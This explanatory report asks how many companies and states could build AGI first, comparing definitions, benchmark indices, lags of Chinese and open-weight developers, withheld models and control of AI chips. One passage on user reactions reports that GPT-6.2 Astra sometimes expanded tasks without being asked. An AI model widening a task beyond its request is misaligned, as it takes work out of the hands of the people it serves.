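# How many actors could develop AGI first, and what the number means for safety and governance

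## What counts as a contender, and why the number matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build one, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. The number of developers that could plausibly get there first matters because of two opposing fears: that many rivals will skimp on safety to win, and that a single winner will hold too much power. The count depends on how one defines AGI and which organisations one treats as separate.

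A contender is an organisation or state that has a non-negligible chance of building AGI first and can decide for itself how fast and how safely to proceed. This excludes a university group with no computing power and a subsidiary whose parent company sets its schedule. Contenders compete at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any AI model, released or not, has reached so far. The leader's lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability.

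A race is a competition in which being first is worth enough that rivals may give up safety for speed, so there can be several contenders without a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), even though many Americans already describe a race between the US and China.

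### How the definition changes the count

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This standard is fairly loose, because "most" leaves room for failures and unpaid work does not count. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. If he is right, there are no contenders left to count, because the contest to be first is over.

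OpenAI did not formally make that claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows, but neither score translates directly into a share of economically valuable work. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The same article reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had not defined AGI, and judged that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition.

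Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter standard. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". It would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and he would also require physical skill. In January 2026 he thought this was five to ten years away. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that by October he expected it in two to three years. That is a large revision for one year, but it is still undecided who will get there first.

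Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a definition between these two that evaluators can score. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weight each at 10 percent, and adapt tests made for people. A total of 100 percent counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that strength in other abilities cannot make such a system AGI, because the definition requires it to match the adult in all ten.

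Even on a fixed test, a model's score can depend heavily on the conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard rules, which remove that reasoning after each move, it scored 62.7 percent, according to Business Standard.

A loose definition of AGI favours the current leaders, since present methods and enough chips may be sufficient to meet it. A strict definition tends to add contenders and even out their chances, because it gives followers time to catch up. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that one or two more big breakthroughs are probably necessary, in areas such as continual learning and memory. A developer that is currently behind can make such a breakthrough, although the longer effort also costs more, and some developers may run out of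 money.

The word "first" is also ambiguous, because different developers could be first to different milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that conducts the entire cycle of AI research without people and one that makes human labour economically obsolete. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a series of transformative changes may be a better description than a single step when AGI arrives. If so, the developer that reaches the most closely watched milestone first may not be the first to reach one that matters more.

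### Three different counts

The broadest count includes every project working towards AGI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, compiled one from openly published information. They found 72 projects across 37 countries, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. They called this a lower bound because they had found many projects that a 2017 edition missed. The count measures activity and gives little indication of who might develop AGI first.

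Far fewer developers are close enough to be first. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, according to Fried. Anthropic, a rival American developer, had long-term computing commitments of more than $417 billion by early 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Almost none of the 72 can afford computing on this scale. The exact cutoff is a matter of judgement, because "close enough" depends on how long the leader will take to reach AGI. A developer six months behind has little chance if steady progress brings the leader to AGI next month, but a fair one if the leader stalls for a year.

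The number of independent decision-makers can be smaller still. Anthropic is a good test case. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent after its stock-market listing, but that neither stake carries votes and the founders keep control. Amazon also has no board seat. Judged by votes, Anthropic is clearly independent.

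Anthropic's supply of computing power complicates the matter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes a commitment to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, whether or not Anthropic uses them, and up to $15 billion of Amazon financing that arrives in instalments as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones. Amazon and Google also build competing models. Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power, according to Reuters. This doesn't show that Amazon or Google sets Anthropic's pace, but a supplier could slow a developer without having the votes to control it, and one supplier may be able to do this to several developers at once. The ownership stakes also reduce the rivalry somewhat, since Google would share in the gains if Anthropic beat it.

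Governments could shrink the count much further. At present the United States largely lets the companies set the pace. Its review of models before release is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra for extra safety testing. But in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. If the federal government took control of the leading American laboratories, several contenders would become one. Writers on international security often count this way already, treating the United States and China as the only two parties.

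Companies can also merge their efforts by agreement. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

### What the first to arrive might gain

The most ordinary prize is money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and a system that could do most office work would presumably earn far more. But these figures show the size of the market, not the value of being first. If a follower can sell a nearly equal product a few months later, the winner benefits from its head start only briefly.

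A head start would matter more if AI took over AI research. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its systems become good enough to make research go ten times faster. In those six months it makes progress that would once have taken five years, while its follower still works at the old speed. The gap in capability becomes very wide, though the lead is still six months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), uses this reasoning to claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", since it might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. But if chips or slow experiments limit the speed-up to a factor of two, the same lead is worth only one year of progress.

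The most an actor could gain by developing AGI first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as, in effect, enough military advantage to take over the world. The argument is that AGI would lead to self-accelerating research, then to superintelligence, and then to weapons or strategies that no rival could counter, though any of these steps could fail.

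Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the last link requires the leader to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They add that if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the state leading its development would not necessarily gain any such advantage. Some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

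Others doubt that anyone could keep a sufficient lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that present cybersecurity cannot prevent a state from stealing a model, and that a well-resourced adversary could halt work at a data centre almost immediately. Theft would cut a lead of months to days, at least if the thief had the chips to run the model. Leads can also shrink without theft. Bergal, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, observed that large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams follow close behind and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources.

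These doubts are serious, and the case for a lasting advantage rests on forecasts that nobody has been able to test. But the doubts may do little to make a race less intense, because contenders act on what they expect to gain by winning. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a rival's first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### How the number could matter

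More contenders could raise the pressure on each to cut corners; OpenAI already worried in its Charter about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". More contenders also mean more chances for someone to err, and Bergal thought an existential disaster much more likely if more than a few well-resourced actors could build AGI. Common limits also get harder to agree on as more parties have to sign. But a larger field leaves each actor with less power. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), warns of "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence. A larger field may also try more approaches to safety, so laboratories need not all share the same blind spots.

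These effects do not all depend on the same count of actors. The pressure to cut corners comes mostly from rivals close enough to win. Accidents can come from anyone able to build the system, including a developer that does so a year after the first, while negotiations depend on the number of independent decision-makers.

A plain count also treats a favourite and a long shot alike. The effective number of contenders corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared chances of being first:

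N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Suppose six contenders have chances of 35, 30, 20, 5, 5 and 5 percent of developing AGI first. The squares are 0.1225, 0.09, 0.04 and three times 0.0025, which add up to 0.26. One divided by 0.26 gives an effective number of about 3.8, so the contest is about as open as one between four equal rivals. If all six had the same chance, the effective number would be six. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

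The measure reflects who controls the contenders as well as how capable they are. If one government took charge of the three favourites in this example, their chances would combine to 85 percent and the effective number would fall to about 1.4, even though four contenders would remain. But the measure is a poor guide to the risk of accidents, because each of the 5 percent contenders adds only about 0.3 to the effective number, yet any of them that built AGI could make a fatal mistake as easily as the favourite.

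## Which developers lead, judged by their models

The 2020 survey included 72 projects because they aimed to build AGI, so a small academic group with a theory of the mind could appear beside DeepMind. The survey could not rank the projects because it had no common test of what their systems could do.

The leading developers now all build large general-purpose models, so evaluators can give those models the same tests. The results point to a much shorter list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at or very near the top in late 2026. Meta was about four months behind in the spring of that year, and the best Chinese developers were roughly five to eight months behind. Elon Musk's company xAI is harder to place.

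### How an index combines benchmarks

Once the best models score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It links the benchmarks using models tested on more than one of them. If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help to show how much harder the new one is, so even models with no benchmark in common can be compared.

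For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A steep benchmark separates models sharply, but only within a narrow range of capability, so it soon stops distinguishing them as they improve. Epoch estimates difficulties and capabilities together, choosing the values that best fit all the results, and requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. It set the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

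A single score for each model makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they mostly are. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and it was nearly as high between different subjects (0.68) as within one (0.79). But the order can still change from subject to subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On mathematics alone, Astra set a record of 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

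The testing company Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index more simply, by choosing the tests and fixing their weights. In the September 2026 version, it gave 30 percent to work that a model carries out as an agent, 30 percent to general knowledge and document tasks, and 20 percent each to coding and scientific reasoning. These weights reflect a judgement about which abilities matter, and different weights could change the ranking of models. Scores from different versions are also not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* records a score of 53 for that model in September and 57 on the current version, because the tests changed while the model stayed the same.

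Three companies held or shared first place on this index within three months in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then led until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place with 62, pushing Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, into third, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

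### From a gap in score to a lead in months

Gaps between models are easier to interpret in months than in index points, because a five-point gap means little to most readers and means different things on different indices. The usual way to convert points to months is to find when the frontier first reached the score of a follower's model.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 153.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first model to reach that level, with a score of 153.4. Alibaba was therefore about six months behind.

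The highest score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. When Qwen3.7-Max came out, it trailed the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3), by 8.1 points. At that pace, the gap amounts to a lag of between six and seven months, which is close to the first estimate.

The table applies the look-up method to one strong model from each main developer, using Epoch's scores for models released between February and June 2026.

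| Developer | Model and release date | ECI score | First model to reach that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.3 | itself | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | under 2 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 months |
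| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8½ months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |

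These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch's error range for Qwen3.7-Max runs from 150.8 to 160.4. The bottom of that range is about the level of GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and the top is nearly that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than a month old at the time. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller than this range implies, because the ranges of nearly all the models stretch upwards in the same way. This suggests that much of the error is shared and would move the leader's and follower's scores together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) explains that Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026 partly so that it could compare two models directly.

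The lag found by this look-up is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. It equals the time the follower needs to catch up only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. Alibaba's best models gained nine points between September 2025 and May 2026, so at that pace Alibaba would need about seven months to gain the missing 8.1. If AI begins to speed up research at the leading companies first, the time a follower needs could become much longer or shorter than the lag, depending on whether the follower gets the same help from AI.

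No model has led Epoch's index for long since GPT-4, which held the top spot for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is equivalent to less than two months of progress and is well within the margin of error, so it would be a weak basis for giving OpenAI a better chance than Anthropic of reaching AGI.

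xAI's position moved more than most. Its Grok 4, from July 2025, was about three months behind the frontier on the same method, so the eight months in the table would be a substantial loss of ground. A later model did better on at least one test. In September 2026 Grok 4.6 scored 66.7 percent on a set of 657 office workflows that Artificial Analysis runs, just behind GPT-6 Astra's 68.5 percent. One good result on one type of task isn't enough to put xAI back at the frontier, but it is a reason not to drop it from the count.

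### The Chinese and open-weight lag

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and modify it. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so estimates of the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag tend to be similar. The two can still differ, because not all Chinese models are open. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek published the weights of their models listed in the table, but Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service. In June 2026 Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model in the table, about half a point ahead of the best open-weight model.

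DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The look-up on Epoch's scores gives eight and a half months. The estimates may differ partly because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, one day before DeepSeek released V4, so DeepSeek presumably compared V4 with older models. V4 was 8.2 points behind the previous leader, GPT-5.4 Pro. At the frontier's recent pace, that is six to seven months, close to the top of DeepSeek's range.

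The same release also changed the estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On 20 April the model was 6.5 points behind the leader, or about five months. Three days later it was 9.9 points behind, or about eight months, although nothing had changed at Moonshot. The look-up method avoids this jump but creates another. Kimi K2.6 scored only 1.7 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet its lag in the table is more than three months shorter. This is because a single release in November 2025 raised the frontier from 150.5 to 153.4, and the two models' scores fall on either side of 150.5. Jumps this large can by themselves explain a difference of two or three months between published estimates.

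A more serious problem is that the scores may overstate the ability of the trailing developers' models. A developer can train a model towards well-known benchmarks, which raises its score by more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap to the closed models could be larger than the index suggests. Tests with secret questions partly address this, and Artificial Analysis raised their share of its index from 40 to 45 percent in September 2026. On that version, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, while GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-strongest open-weight model, scored 42. On the office workflows, whose questions are secret, the larger GLM-5.3 reached 62.2 percent, only about six points below Astra. So leaked or familiar questions don't fully explain the Chinese models' deficit, and its size varies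 with the kind of work.

On balance, a Chinese lag of five to nine months fits the measurements from the first half of 2026 better than DeepSeek's figure of three to six. The test scores can't show whether the lag will last, because they don't measure who has the chips to keep up.

The open-weight lag is a rough estimate of how long a capability stays limited to the few companies that can build it before anyone with enough hardware can run it. It is more relevant to how many actors could cause an accident than to who will develop AGI first.

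### Equal scores and unequal work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tie on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 did much better on tasks from Epoch's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these tasks to both models and four others. Human graders compared the results with the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though none of the six models met the standard on any task.

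In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. Benchmarks rarely catch these failures because their questions usually state what counts as a good answer, which an employee often has to work out. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test covers the work of one small research organisation, so the size of the gap may differ at a bank or a chip designer.

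Users' reports, though not a random sample, point to the same weakness as Epoch's graded test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found that most were negative. People with very hard, well-defined problems, especially in mathematics, were often impressed. Others complained that the model misjudged what they wanted or expanded the task without being asked. At Every, a company of about 30 people, nobody who tested the model on the company's work switched to it.

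Other evaluators rank the models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance, but judged it poor at software engineering. They called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated. Part of Astra's advantage came from the tasks that the benchmark files under alignment (whether a model acts as people intend), on which Astra scored 37.6 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3, according to the figures Mowshowitz quotes. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. That behaviour is valuable, but unlike better reasoning, it is not evidence that a model is closer to AGI.

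The ranking also depends on how much computing evaluators allow. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting, where it reasons longest, but one setting lower it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. When the previous versions tied at 53 in September, Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. A developer that runs its own model on its own chips may care less about price than a customer does, so the ranking at maximum effort is probably the better guide to what the companies can do internally.

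The abilities that matter most for reaching AGI first may be those that speed up AI research, and the evidence on who leads in them conflicts. Anthropic's models do better in software engineering and on Epoch's research tasks. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra holds the record on TasteVal, a test of how well models choose experiments. Mowshowitz notes that some leakage may have affected the score and that another commentator, Gwern, found serious problems with the test. No available measurement justifies a firm choice between the two companies.

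### Models that the public cannot test

All of these comparisons depend on when a company lets others use its models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. xAI's Grok 4, which has the same ECI score as o3 (147.1), came out on 9 July 2025. xAI was therefore less than three months behind counting from o3's release, but more than six months behind counting from its announcement, assuming that OpenAI already had a model of the same quality in December. OpenAI must have first had such a model internally even earlier, but outsiders do not know when.

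Some systems never enter the public rankings. Epoch's records list Google DeepMind's mathematics system, the AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and without an ECI score. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A specialised system like these could be years ahead of the public models in one field without changing any developer's place in a general index.

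Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a general model that was well ahead of its developer's public products. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to secure their software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic's best public model that month, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3 on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards, scored 161.0 when Anthropic released it on 9 June. If Mythos was about as capable as Fable 5, the public ranking in April understated Anthropic's position by nearly five points, or almost four months of progress, which is as large as Meta's whole lag in the table.

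Two outside evaluation groups, Epoch AI and METR, tested Mythos Preview before its limited release, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation. Anthropic also had an internal version of the ECI, but it relied on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks that had few results in common with Epoch's. Its scores therefore could not be compared with rivals' scores on the public version.

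Even the size of the leap in hacking was uncertain. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a review of whether the model lived up to its reputation. The reviewers concluded that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding such flaws was unclear. A general index would have missed much of this leap because one narrow skill improved much more than the average.

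Mythos Preview put Anthropic months ahead of its own public models but, as far as ECI scores can show, only weeks ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described GPT-5.5 as the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The larger GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the ECI, slightly more than Fable 5 did in June.

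Unreleased models could distort the comparison with China more. If American companies hold back their best models for several months and Chinese companies release theirs almost at once, China's real lag exceeds the one in the table by roughly the difference between the two delays. If Chinese companies hold models back for just as long, the delays cancel out. Test scores cannot distinguish these cases, because the public indices include only models that developers have let others run.

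## Which companies and countries have the chips, money and people

Test scores measure existing models, but to reach AGI first, a developer must also be able to pay for later ones. Five American developers have the most resources to do this, and Microsoft and Amazon have enough to join them. All the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 would have equipped roughly one developer of OpenAI's size.

### The price of staying at the frontier

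The most familiar cost is the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Many large companies could afford that.

Before the final training run, a developer has to find out what is worth training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for research and development. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that OpenAI never released.

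Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This includes the cost of running its models for customers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026.

The largest data centres now draw as much power as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824. A typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and Microsoft plans to complete a centre more than twice that size in 2028.

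The frontier developers can't pay for all this out of their profits, so outside investors and the big cloud companies have so far supplied the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, and Epoch estimated that the five largest were about to spend more than their operations bring in. If investors lost confidence, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably suffer more than Google DeepMind, whose parent has other large businesses. The number of contenders could then fall even if none had fallen behind technically.

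Skilled people are also expensive. An older Epoch AI study found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. But researchers can change employers, so a well-known one can start a new laboratory with a strong team, though paying for its chips is harder. In the month The Information published *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, Nvidia was reported to be discussing a $2.5 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. That investment would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about three weeks.

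### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped developers used for research and for serving customers at the end of 2025. The unit is the equivalent of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
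|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | cloud companies |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

If each developer's chance of reaching AGI first were proportional to its compute, the effective number of contenders would be 4.5. That is probably too high, because Meta's and SpaceXAI's models have trailed those of the other three developers. The ranking by compute has also changed since these figures were compiled. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so the gap between them has narrowed.

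Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that rent them out or use them for other work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's figures imply a world total of roughly 22 million H100 equivalents, so the five developers in the table used just over a quarter of the total. Microsoft and Amazon could equip a frontier lab by redirecting chips they already have, but they would need to catch up on models and would lose rental income.

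Google is in the strongest position. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about three quarters of that runs on chips Google designed. At the end of 2025, DeepMind was using less than a third of Google's compute. If Google decided that AGI was close, it could give DeepMind far more compute without buying more chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Anthropic even rents Colossus 1, the first of SpaceX's big data centres, though SpaceX is a direct rival. The investment firm InterCapital describes what appears to be this lease as worth up to $45 billion and says either side can end it on 90 days' notice, which is too little time for anyone to build a replacement that large.

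Anthropic rents three kinds of chip from three suppliers, so losing one supplier would slow it down but probably not stop it. Amazon also has a reason to keep supplying chips, because its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But this incentive would weaken if Amazon thought its own laboratory was about to reach AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic can set their own pace as long as their suppliers keep to their contracts, and suppliers would be most tempted to break them near the end of a race.

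### Chips in the United States and China

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner, gives Chinese companies a lower share of just over 5 percent, but leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as lower bounds because outsiders know little about its data centres.

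American export controls cause much of this gap. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. The department started requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but agreed in July to let sales resume. China then restricted imports of the chip.

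The United States now also licenses sales of the much stronger H200 if the exporter can show that the sales won't reduce supplies for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so a sale of that size would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. A single licensing decision could therefore change the number of serious Chinese contenders faster than years of domestic investment could.

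Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

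China's production of AI chips is limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. South Korean companies make much of this memory, and China has only begun to produce it in quantity. Using Chinese memory alone, Huawei might produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. At that point, Huawei's weaker processors would also limit it, because export controls keep China from getting the machines that print the densest circuits.

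Even at four percent of Nvidia's output, Huawei's production for 2026 exceeds all the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, so China could equip at least one large laboratory with domestic chips if it concentrated them there. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to be used for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. But the software for these chips is buggy and poorly documented, which makes them harder to use, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

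Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes China's largest known site of this kind, a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power and about 81,000 H100 equivalents. The site has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its compute, which shows the difference in quality.

Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000.

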